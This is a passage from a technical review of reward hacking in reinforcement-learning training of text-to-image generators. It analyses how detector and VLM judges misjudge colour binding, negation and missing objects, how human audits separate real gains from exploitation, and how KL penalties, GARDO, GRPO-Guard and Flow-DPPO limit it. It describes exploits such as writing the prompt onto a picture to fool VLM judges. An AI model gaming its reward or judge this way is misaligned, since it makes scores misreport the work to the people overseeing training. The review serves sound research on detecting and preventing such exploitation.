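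Haputhanthri and colleagues also found that the binding errors disappeared in their tasks when they trained VLMs to write down the coordinates of each object in turn before answering. A judge could do the same, although generating a list of coordinates takes longer than generating a single yes or no.

### Colour from a cut-out

A detector reward such as GenEval's can match colours to objects without understanding grammar, because it uses a mask to cut out each object and classifies the colour of that cut-out alone. It therefore doesn't matter that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words.

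The weak points are the steps before and after the classifier. Mask2Former recognises 80 kinds of object, including sports balls but not cubes, so this prompt needs a detector that accepts free text. If the ball is in front of the cube, an inaccurate mask for the cube can include part of the ball. A cube with one red face and one blue face gets only the colour that the classifier scores higher. Some detector rewards, such as the one Jiang and colleagues used, skip the colour check, so a picture with the colours swapped passes.

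Colours near a boundary are another difficulty. Elfatairy and colleagues, whose pipeline uses a newer detector and a newer relative of CLIP, accept every colour $v$ whose score $s_v$ is close to the best one:

$$\text{accepted} = \{v : s_v \geq s_{\max} - 0.5\}$$

Suppose a ball scores 10.2 for red, 9.9 for orange and 8.5 for pink. It then counts as both red and orange, and it fails both "a non-red ball" and "a non-orange ball". This rule is a sensible way to avoid false confidence in a benchmark, but in a reward it would give a muddy red-orange ball full credit for either colour. Accepting only the top-scoring colour is stricter, but a tiny shift in hue can then move the reward from 0 to 1.

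Cropping has also lost much of its advantage over asking a VLM questions. On the 100 colour pictures in the same study, the cut-out method reached a rank correlation of 0.75 with human labels. Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.83 when it answered one question per object and statement, but only 0.70 when it answered a single question about the whole prompt. All three figures have large uncertainties. Over all 600 pictures, the detector pipeline and the best VLM were about level (kappa of 0.72 and 0.74), though the researchers had used 140 of those pictures to set the pipeline's thresholds. The pipeline needs only a tenth of the VLM's memory, however.

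### When the object is missing

Even when a question links an attribute to the right object, a judge may answer it wrongly if that object is missing, for example by saying yes to a red cube when the image only has a red ball. Ban, Xie and colleagues turned the dependency rule from *Davidsonian Scene Graph* into a training reward. Their system starts with the questions that don't depend on any others. If a question fails, every question that depends on it, directly or indirectly, scores 0. An answer of "irrelevant" also counts as 0. In their 10,000 training prompts, nearly two thirds of the questions depend on another one, so the rule can affect much of the reward.

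The next table uses the four binding questions for the cube and the ball. In picture C, the judge wrongly says that the missing cube is red. In the last column, the judge also gets the colours of the swapped picture wrong.

| Picture | Reward, no rule | Advantage | Reward, with rule | Advantage | Advantage with rule, B misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: red cube, blue ball | 1.00 | +1.51 | 1.00 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
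| B: blue cube, red ball | 0.50 | −0.90 | 0.50 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| C: blue ball, red ball | 0.75 | +0.30 | 0.50 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| D: red cube only | 0.50 | −0.90 | 0.50 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

The rule discourages a picture that has no cube, which training would otherwise reinforce. It doesn't help with picture B if the judge mixes up the colours, because both objects exist and no parent question fails. It also can't restore a question that the language model never wrote.

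The rule also makes errors on parent questions more damaging, because a "no" fails the questions that depend on it. Ban, Xie and colleagues print the answers that one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave for a picture of the god Vishnu with eight arms. The judge said that four arms extended from each shoulder when it was asked one question at a time. When it was asked all the questions at once, it said they didn't, and the rule then failed all eight questions about what the hands were holding or signalling. In the training prompts, as many as 52 questions depend on a single answer.

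Requiring every named object to appear helps with some negated prompts but conflicts with others. For "a non-wooden bench", a picture without a bench contains no wooden bench, so a generator could earn credit by leaving the bench out. Elfatairy and colleagues use this requirement to prevent that. For "a table with no cups", the same requirement would reject a correct picture. The instructions that Ban, Xie and colleagues used make any question about two objects depend on the existence of both. If the language model writes "Are there cups?" and makes "Is the table free of cups?" depend on it, a correct picture fails the first question and therefore the second.

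### Which errors have changed a trained generator?

Ban, Xie and colleagues tested the dependency rule by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on PickScore plus the checklist, once with the rule and once with every question scored on its own. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the two generators' pictures for 1,000 new prompts. The generator trained without the rule won 45.8% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

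Ignoring dependencies made the trained generator slightly worse, though some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. The comparison covered overall quality as well as prompt match, and it doesn't show whether the generator trained without the rule left out more objects, which is the fault the rule should prevent.

The evidence described here on negation and binding comes from tests of judges and of finished generators. It is only a prediction that a judge that misreads "no" would train a generator to add cups, or that one that mixes up colours would train it to swap them.

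The available training results give little support to the prediction about colours. Colour scores rose under the colour-blind detector reward of Jiang and colleagues, and attribute binding stayed level under the written scores that Liu, He and colleagues tried. Neither experiment counted swapped pictures separately. The prediction about negation is easier to test because the two wordings of the question already produce very different rates of false approval. The test would take two training runs on prompts like "a non-wooden bench", one for each wording, and people would only have to count the wooden benches.

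## How can exploitation be told apart from real improvement?

A rising reward for "a non-wooden bench" has three possible causes. The generator may draw fewer wooden benches, or it may draw wooden benches that the judge accepts. It may also draw correct benches as often as before, but in a form that the judge recognises more reliably. For a judge that passes or fails each picture, one equation covers all three:

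$$p = c\,s + (1-c)\,f$$

Here $p$ is the share of pictures that the judge passes, $c$ the share that people consider correct, $s$ the share of correct pictures that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of wrong pictures that it passes. A rise in $c$ is real improvement, and a rise in $f$ is exploitation. A rise in $s$ increases $p$ without making more pictures correct, but it doesn't make wrong pictures more likely to pass.

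The training reward gives only $p$. To find the rest, people have to label whether the same pictures meet the requirement that the reward is supposed to measure. A rising $p$ while $c$ stalls or falls indicates hacking. An independent measure of the same requirement can replace the human labels if it doesn't share the judge's errors.

Bhatnagar compared a GenEval-trained generator with the original generator, using a VLM to pick from 16 of the original's pictures. This comparison lets us separate the three causes. The trained generator was ahead by 5.5 points when people judged the pictures, but behind by 0.5 with the VLM judge. It was ahead by 10.8 with a second judge, which applied GenEval's rules to boxes from a different detector. The table splits each judge's figure by cause, setting whatever is held constant to the average of the two sides.

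| Source of the trained generator's lead | Detector judge | VLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| More correct pictures ($c$) | +4.0 | +3.8 |
| Correct pictures recognised more often ($s$) | +7.9 | 0.0 |
| Wrong pictures approved less often ($f$) | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| Total | +10.8 | −0.5 |

Most of the trained generator's lead under the detector judge comes from $s$. The judge passed 89.7% of the trained generator's correct pictures but only 78.9% of the correct picks. The difference was about 21 points on prompts with colours, where the judge uses the same CLIP classifier as the reward, and about 5 points on other prompts. Using a colour classifier trained elsewhere did not remove the difference. Object size doesn't explain it either, because the trained generator drew smaller objects on average. The comparison is not a clean before-and-after test, since a VLM had selected the picks.

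### Correct but less attractive

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as rising scores on images that people judge to be of lower quality or to contain undesirable patterns. This definition covers both false gains and real gains that come with losses elsewhere. If a generator learns to draw the requested objects but loses the background, the gain in faithfulness is real, though the loss may outweigh it. A fall in aesthetics alone therefore doesn't show that the objects are wrong.

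Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, give an example of each. They trained FLUX.1-dev with their own method, GDRO, and with Flow-GRPO. One reward used OCR software to read the words in a picture and compare them with the words in the prompt. Twenty-one people then looked at 20 sets of four pictures and picked a winner on each of three questions, or declared a tie between the trained versions.

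| Version | OCR score | Wins on text accuracy | Wins on prompt match | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie between trained versions | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Between steps 160 and 400, the OCR score rose by 0.08, but people mostly saw no difference in the text and liked the pictures less. This looks like hacking, but with only 20 sets, a rise of 0.08 amounts to fewer than two fully corrected pictures, which people could have missed. In one example that shows a likely mechanism, GDRO wrote readable words that slanted too much for the OCR software, which gave them 0.50. Flow-GRPO wrote them larger and straighter, and scored 1.0.

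The run on the GenEval reward is harder to call hacking. As the GenEval score under Flow-GRPO rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and then 0.89, UnifiedReward's rating of prompt match, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.30 to 3.44 and then 3.45, while its rating of style fell from 3.24 to 3.11 and then 3.09. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the version that scored 0.89 severely hacked. They argue that prompt match can't reveal the damage because GenEval's prompts mention only objects and their attributes. But a flat drawing can still contain the yellow table and pink dog that a prompt asks for, so these ratings are also consistent with a real gain in prompt match and a loss in style.

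They combine both sides in a corrected score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat u - 3) + 0.2$$

Here $r$ is the OCR or GenEval score and $\hat u$ is the average of UnifiedReward's ratings for match, coherence and style. For GenEval, the paper leaves out the match rating because that rating rises along with what the paper regards as hacking. The corrected score for Flow-GRPO on GenEval rises from 0.465 before training to 0.476 at step 680, then falls to 0.464 at step 920. The paper treats the peak as the point where hacking takes over.

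Where that peak falls depends on the number subtracted. Wang, Chen and colleagues chose 3 because most averages lie between 3 and 4. If they had subtracted 1, the lowest possible rating, step 920 would score higher than step 680. The order of the two versions flips when the subtracted number is about 2.7 for GenEval, and about 2.2 for the two OCR versions. The corrected score therefore depends on a choice about how much weight to give reward relative to appearance. It is useful for deciding when to stop training, but it can't show whether a gain in faithfulness is false. They also note that UnifiedReward doesn't measure the degree of hacking precisely.

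### What people found when they checked GenEval

Human labels are the most direct check, but only if annotators judge faithfulness and beauty separately. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), which also trains on an OCR reward, collects separate labels for text accuracy and visual quality. That is the right design, but the only annotator was one of the paper's authors.

In *GenEval 2* (December 2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues ran a much larger check. They collected 23,226 annotations of pictures that eight generators had made for GenEval's 553 prompts. Six of the generators also made pictures from longer, rewritten versions of the prompts. Three people judged each picture's match to the prompt and its quality, and all three agreed on the match for 85.1% of the pictures. The table shows results for six of the generators on the original prompts.

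| Generator | GenEval score | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval slightly overrated the oldest generator and underrated the newer ones, by 17.7 points for Gemini. Hacking would push the score above the human figure, so underrating is the opposite error. Kamath and colleagues call it benchmark drift, meaning that the judge stayed the same while the pictures became less like those it handles well. In the equation, $s$ fell. For example, the detector learned what a dining table looks like from COCO, where tables mostly appear from above with chairs or people around them, and it mistook a table drawn by the newer generator Bagel for a bench.

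Drift matters for training because a generator could recover the missing points just by changing the viewpoint and surroundings of an object. If it drew every table from above and surrounded it with chairs, its GenEval score would rise even if it drew no more tables correctly than before. This is an inference, because the audit didn't compare generators before and after training on GenEval.

Some arithmetic supports it, however. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score to 95%, almost 20 points above Gemini's. People judge 93.1% of Gemini's pictures correct, so even a perfect generator could be only 6.9 points more accurate. If the two scores are comparable, the detector must account for the rest of the gap, either by recognising more of the trained generator's correct pictures or by approving more of its wrong ones. Bhatnagar's labels suggest the first.

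They also show that much of the training gain is real. For prompts that specify an object's position, people judged a single picture from the trained generator correct 92% of the time. They found a correct picture among eight from the untrained generator for only 52% of these prompts. On prompts with everyday objects that the reward's detector can't detect, the share of pictures that passed both of Bhatnagar's automatic judges rose from 67.1% to 92.8%. The generator can't have learned the detector's errors on these objects, because the detector never scored them.

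### How independent is a second judge?

Human labels are expensive, so most papers evaluate the trained generator with a held-out judge, which was not used in training. Suppose two judges each approve 20% of wrong pictures, and training fills the generator's output with wrong pictures that the first judge approves. The second judge still approves only 20% of these pictures if its errors are unrelated to the first's, which reveals the exploitation, but it approves all of them if its errors are the same.

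Judges with different names can share errors because they share components. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, both use CLIP. In Bhatnagar's experiment, the picker and the VLM judge came from different families, but both contained a Qwen language model. Similar training data can also lead to shared errors. Text inside captioned web images often describes what the image shows, so separately trained models may all learn to treat text as evidence of an image's content.

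Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested this kind of error directly. They wrote the full generation prompt onto 500 pictures by DALL-E 3, many of which deliberately didn't match it, and asked eight VLMs from the GPT, LLaVA and Qwen families to rate the match. Average ratings rose for all eight judges. These are the results of five of them for indoor scenes:

| Judge | Original picture | With the prompt written on it |
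|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 2.30 |

Most judges also gave brighter pictures higher ratings. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes reduced the effect of the written prompt only from 5.8% to 5.3%. If a generator learned to add captions, a held-out VLM from another company would therefore probably rate its pictures higher too.

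Requiring approval from two judges with different weaknesses reduces false approvals. Bhatnagar counted a picture as correct only if both the detector judge and the VLM judge passed it. This rule let through only 7% to 11% of wrong pictures, but it also rejected 13% of the trained generator's correct pictures and 22% of the correct picks. A comparison between generators can still be unfair if one judge recognises one generator's pictures more easily.

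The measure also has to test the same requirement as the reward. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward, raising its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.97. CLIPScore on the same test prompts rose from 0.289 to 0.316. They conclude in an appendix that the GenEval gain is "not attributable to reward hacking".

The rise in CLIPScore is evidence against a collapse, because a generator that had stopped drawing the requested objects would probably have scored lower. But the largest part of the GenEval gain came from position, which rose from 0.24 to 0.98. Because CLIP largely ignores word order, a generator that had fooled the detector about positions could show the same rise in CLIPScore. CLIPScore also isn't fully independent of the reward, since GenEval's colour check relies on CLIP.

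PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28 in the same run. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to GenEval rewarding simple, unambiguous pictures, which would make the drop a trade-off rather than evidence of a false gain. They are more cautious in the main text than in the appendix, and say there that the redesigned training doesn't eliminate reward hacking. They may well be right that most of the gain is real, given what people saw in Bhatnagar's pictures from another GenEval-trained version of the same generator, but CLIPScore can't establish that.

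Replacing CLIPScore with an older question-answering score might not have helped. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* ranked pictures by number of errors and found that TIFA and the scene-graph method were not significantly better than CLIPScore at reproducing that order.

### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built a newer score, Soft-TIFA, for their replacement benchmark. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three red apples" has three atoms. A template turns each atom into one question, so no language model can forget one. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers, and $P_i$ is the probability it gives to the expected answer to question $i$. There are two ways to average the probabilities:

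$$S_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{GM}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P_i\right)^{1/N}$$

If the VLM gives 0.95 to the apples, 0.95 to the colour and 0.10 to the number, the arithmetic mean is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.45. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right, while the geometric mean is closer to a measure of whether the whole picture is right, because a single low value lowers it sharply.

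Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with people by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA with the same VLM. When VQAScore used each of three successive Qwen models, it agreed well with people on generators older than the model and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement declined less, perhaps because small questions depend less on the overall look of a picture.

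An AUROC computed over a whole benchmark may overstate how well a training reward works. Generators usually fail on prompts with ten atoms and often succeed on prompts with three, so a reward can raise its AUROC somewhat just by separating hard prompts from easy ones. Training requires ranking images made for the same prompt, which is harder.

The agreement was also measured on eight released generators, and Kamath and colleagues don't describe any of them as trained on Soft-TIFA. Nobody seems to have trained a generator on it and then had people check the pictures. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) trains on GenEval, CLIPScore and two preference rewards, and uses GenEval 2 only as an extra test. If the geometric mean were used as a reward, it would rise most, for the same increase in probability, when the weakest atom improved. If the probability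 for the number of apples rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the geometric mean goes from 0.45 to 0.57, whether the generator has drawn a third apple or written "three" on the table.

### Looking at the pictures

Anyone who sees the turtles under their misspelled caption, or the clock with "4:45" on its face, will notice the trick, so developers should look at the highest-scoring pictures from every run. With a detector reward, hundreds of pictures may share the top score, so a random sample of them is more useful than the first few. It is even more useful to inspect pictures that score high with the training judge but low on a different kind of measure.

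Such a search can show that an exploit exists, but estimating how often it occurs requires a random sample of all pictures. If 2% of all pictures contain a caption, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A small sample can also miss errors. Bhatnagar checked 50 pictures that both automatic judges had passed and found all 50 correct, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of about 6%.

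### A minimal test

A test that covers all the exploits described so far could run as follows:

1. Choose prompts that were not used in training, including some with objects the reward can't recognise. Generate several pictures per prompt before training, at several points during it and at the end, always from the same starting noise.
2. Mix the pictures and hide their origin. Have people from outside the project judge each requirement separately, and quality in a question of its own.
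3. Calculate $c$, $s$ and $f$ for each point in training and each type of requirement.
4. Run the specific checks in the table below.
5. Repeat the training with the suspected fault in the reward repaired. If the problem becomes just as common, the fault didn't cause it.

| Exploit | What people record | Specific check | Sign of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written words | Unrequested text | Paint over the text and score the picture again | Text spreads, and scores drop without it |
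| Surplus objects | Number of each object, including half-hidden ones | Compare with the detector's count | Extra copies spread at full reward, or the detector misses more of them |
| Broken objects | Malformed or merged parts | Compare scores of clean and broken pictures for one prompt | Faults spread and cost nothing |
| Yes-bias | Whether each detail is right | Add questions whose right answer is no | The judge approves a growing share of wrong details |
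| Missed negation | Whether the excluded thing is there | Ask "Are there cups?" and expect a no | Cups spread while the reward rises |
| Swapped attributes | Colour of each object | Score the picture against the swapped prompt | Swaps spread, and both prompts score about the same |
| Easy or uniform scenes | Background, style and variety | Paste the same object onto a plain background | Plain scenes spread, and the plain copy scores higher |

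Most of the labelling effort goes into estimating $f$, because only wrong pictures count towards it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in $f$ from 10% to 20%, people need about 200 wrong pictures from each of the two points they compare. If one picture in four is wrong, they need to label about 800 pictures per point.

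## Which changes to rewards and training reduce exploitation?

Most of the repairs described so far target a single fault, so they help only against faults that a developer already knows about. ArtifactReward lowers the score of broken objects, *WeLM-Image* penalises unrequested text, and the dependency rule gives no credit for the colour of a missing cube. General repairs, which don't require knowing the faults in advance, keep the generator near its starting point, limit how much it changes in one update, add more rewards, or retrain the judge along with the generator.

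### Staying close to the original generator

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the KL penalty. They rated its images for prompts from DrawBench, a varied set of general prompts. Before training, the model scored 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text accuracy and 21.72 on PickScore.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | UnifiedReward |
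|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.07 | 5.39 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 3.66 |

Under the GenEval reward, the penalty did not lower the score on the trained task, and it prevented almost all of the drop in DeQA, which rates image quality. None of the three models in the last columns supplied the reward, so their scores are reasonably independent evidence about quality, but they don't show whether the detector made fewer mistakes.

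With PickScore as the reward, the quality scores held up without the penalty, probably because they overlap with PickScore. But the pictures became less varied, converging on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this, though Liu and colleagues support the point with sample pictures, not a measurement.

A standard formula explains what the penalty can and can't do. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use it to work out the odds that a fully trained generator draws picture $a$ rather than picture $b$:

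$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the judge's rewards for the two pictures, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original generator draws 1,000 correct pictures of six turtles for every picture that fools the judge with a caption. If both kinds get the same reward, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. If the captioned pictures get 0.1 more, the ratio drops to about 82 to 1 with $\beta = 0.04$. With $\beta = 0.01$, captioned pictures outnumber correct ones by 22 to 1.

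The numbers are only illustrative, because real training stops short of this ideal and uses normalised advantages. But they show that the penalty makes rare exploits harder to reach without correcting the judge's errors. The penalty does little about faults that the original generator already produces often. If 40% of that generator's passing pictures have a melted handle that the judge doesn't detect, the share stays at 40% under the formula.

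The penalty also slows real learning. He et al. trained a generator on prompts for one to nine objects. Its counting accuracy was 0.28 before training. After 2,000 steps, it was 0.77 without a penalty, 0.56 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.41 with $\beta = 0.04$. With a penalty, Liu et al. matched the unpenalised GenEval score only by training for longer, and they still saw occasional hacking on certain prompts.

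### Penalising only suspicious pictures

He and colleagues argue that a picture needs the penalty only if its reward is misleading. GARDO therefore compares the training reward with two other models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. For each picture, it computes $w$, the share of the batch that the picture beats under a given model. The suspicion score is

$$U(x) = w\big(\tilde R(x)\big) - \text{mean}_n\, w\big(\hat R_n(x)\big)$$

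where $\tilde R$ is the training reward and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the two other models. Suppose a picture beats 90% of the batch on the detector reward but only 10% on Aesthetic Score and 20% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. If it beats 70% and 80% on the other two, the score is only 0.15. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest scores and lets the generator learn freely from the rest.

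The method has two more parts. One is a moving reference. When the generator has drifted a set distance from the reference model, or after a maximum number of steps, GARDO replaces the reference with a copy of the current generator. The penalty then no longer pulls the generator back towards a model it has outgrown. The other part encourages variety by changing positive advantages:

$$A_i^{\text{shaped}} = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

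Here $d_i$ is the distance from picture $i$ to the most similar picture in its group, measured with the image encoder DINOv3. If two pictures both have an advantage of +1 and their distances are 0.4 and 0.1, the first picture's scaled advantage is four times the second's. The multiplier doesn't apply to negative advantages, so a bad picture can't gain from being unusual.

The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps on the GenEval reward. The third and fourth runs also skip the division by the group's standard deviation, a step that can turn trivial differences into large advantages.

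| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every picture, no division | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

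Dropping the division helped only slightly. GARDO learned as fast as the run without a penalty and avoided about 85% of that run's drop in HPSv3 score. HPSv3 and PickScore are the most informative measures because GARDO uses neither to choose which pictures to penalise. He et al. also list Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as unseen measures, but GARDO uses both during training. The diversity measure is also close to the training term, since both are distances between image features.

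In a GARDO run on text accuracy, the HPSv3 quality score fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400, while text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96. So GARDO slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it.

GARDO's gate is best at catching pictures that score well but look bad, such as the noisy ones with blurred backgrounds that the unpenalised run produced. It would probably miss an attractive picture with a fifth giraffe fading into the mist. It would probably also miss many broken objects, because Aesthetic Score gave the flawed picture the higher score in most of the pairs that Hong and colleagues collected. The gate may also penalise a correct but plain drawing.

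If the generator learns an exploit and GARDO copies it into the moving reference, the penalty then discourages the generator from unlearning it. The diversity term could also favour a picture that exploits the detector in an unusual way, because such a picture has a positive advantage. Both risks are inferences from the method, and He and colleagues don't test for them.

### Limiting each update

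Clipping is meant to keep the probability ratio $\rho_t$ close to 1 in each update. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that it mostly works in one direction. For a step with Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log \rho_t = -\frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot \epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the old and updated generators' average next steps and $\epsilon$ is the random noise in that step. The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive. The ratio therefore tends to fall below 1 and seldom reaches the upper limit, which is the one that restrains updates towards high-scoring pictures. In the Flow-GRPO run that Wang, Liang and colleagues examined, no ratios at all exceeded it. If the judge overrates a picture, nothing then limits how strongly a single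 update reinforces it.

GRPO-Guard removes the first term and rescales what is left:

$$\log \hat\rho_t = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\right) = -\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$$

The result is centred on zero, so both clipping limits work again. The rescaling also makes one clipping range suitable for all steps. A further correction makes the steps' influence on the update more even, reducing its variation from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5.

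The next table compares training with and without GRPO-Guard after the same number of steps. None of the runs used a KL penalty. Quality is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the original generator's score, so 1.00 means no change. The FLUX runs used DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO.

| Generator and reward | Steps | Reward score, without → with | Quality, without → with |
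|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 480 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text accuracy | 540 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard gave higher image quality in every comparison, at nearly the same reward, but on Stable Diffusion with the GenEval reward it recovered only 5 of the 16 points lost. The learning rates also differed (0.0003 without GRPO-Guard and 0.0001 with it on Stable Diffusion), so the same number of steps may not produce equally large updates. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures for GenEval and 100 for text accuracy also favoured GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall, which is better evidence than the model scores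 alone.

Wang, Liang and colleagues say that their method, GRPO-Guard, can't remove hacking that comes from the reward model itself. In the text-accuracy run without GRPO-Guard, lettering filled more and more of the picture until little else was left. Better clipping slows that change, but the reward still measures only whether the letters are correct.

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, object to using the ratio at all, because it depends heavily on the noise in a single step. In an exaggerated case where the KL divergence between the old and updated generators is 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio averages −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. If the permitted band is 0.8 to 1.2, about 61% of ratios fall below it and 25% above it, although the actual change in the generator is the same for all of them.

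Flow-DPPO measures the KL divergence directly. It blocks an update only if the divergence is already too large and the update would probably increase it.

Ping and colleagues trained on GenEval 2, using the geometric version of Soft-TIFA as the reward. They then measured HPSv2 and PickScore on a separate set of prompts:

| Generator | Training | GenEval 2 | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
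| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 12.4 | 0.210 | 19.99 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 0.206 | 19.33 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 0.214 | 19.94 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 0.253 | 20.45 |
| FLUX.2 [klein], 9B | None | 25.4 | 0.230 | 20.05 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 0.280 | 20.84 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 0.167 | 18.45 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 0.285 | 21.27 |

On FLUX.2, GRPO-Guard ended well below the original generator on both outside measures, while plain Flow-GRPO ended above it. So GRPO-Guard's benefit depends on the generator and the settings. Flow-DPPO did better on both generators.

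The GenEval 2 gains may partly reflect exploitation, because the test score is also the training reward. After training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored more than 30 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a much stronger general-purpose generator, which scored 44.6. Some of Stable Diffusion's gain is expected, because the 20,000 training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts. HPSv2 and PickScore can't check counts, so human labels would be needed to tell learning from exploitation.

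### Adding rewards

Adding a second reward reduces the benefit of an exploit that scores badly on it. Ban, Xie and colleagues tested this with their checklist reward and preference rewards. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on HPSv3 alone raised HPSv3 by 33% and lowered the checklist score by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% and improved neither HPSv3 nor PickScore.

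On FLUX.1-dev, training on the checklist reward alone raised the checklist score by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both rewards raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. These scores come from applying the training rewards to new prompts, so they show that both rewards can improve together, but not that the judges' scores were accurate.

The two rewards need a common scale before training adds them. Otherwise the one that varies more within a group decides nearly everything. Ban, Xie and colleagues therefore use group-decoupled normalisation, which turns each reward into its own advantage first:

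$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for picture $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reward. Multi-GRPO, a method in the survey by Liu, He and Li, combines rewards in the same way. The following example uses equal weights.

| Picture | Checklist | Preference score | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
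| A | 1.0 | 0.220 | +1.34 | +0.08 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.226 | +0.46 | +1.08 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.222 | −0.46 | −1.08 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.228 | −1.34 | −0.08 |

If training adds the raw scores, the preference score hardly matters. If it normalises them first, a difference of 0.008 in preference counts almost as much as the difference between meeting 40% and 100% of the checklist. Training then barely reinforces picture A, which is fully correct, and barely penalises D, which fails most of the checklist.

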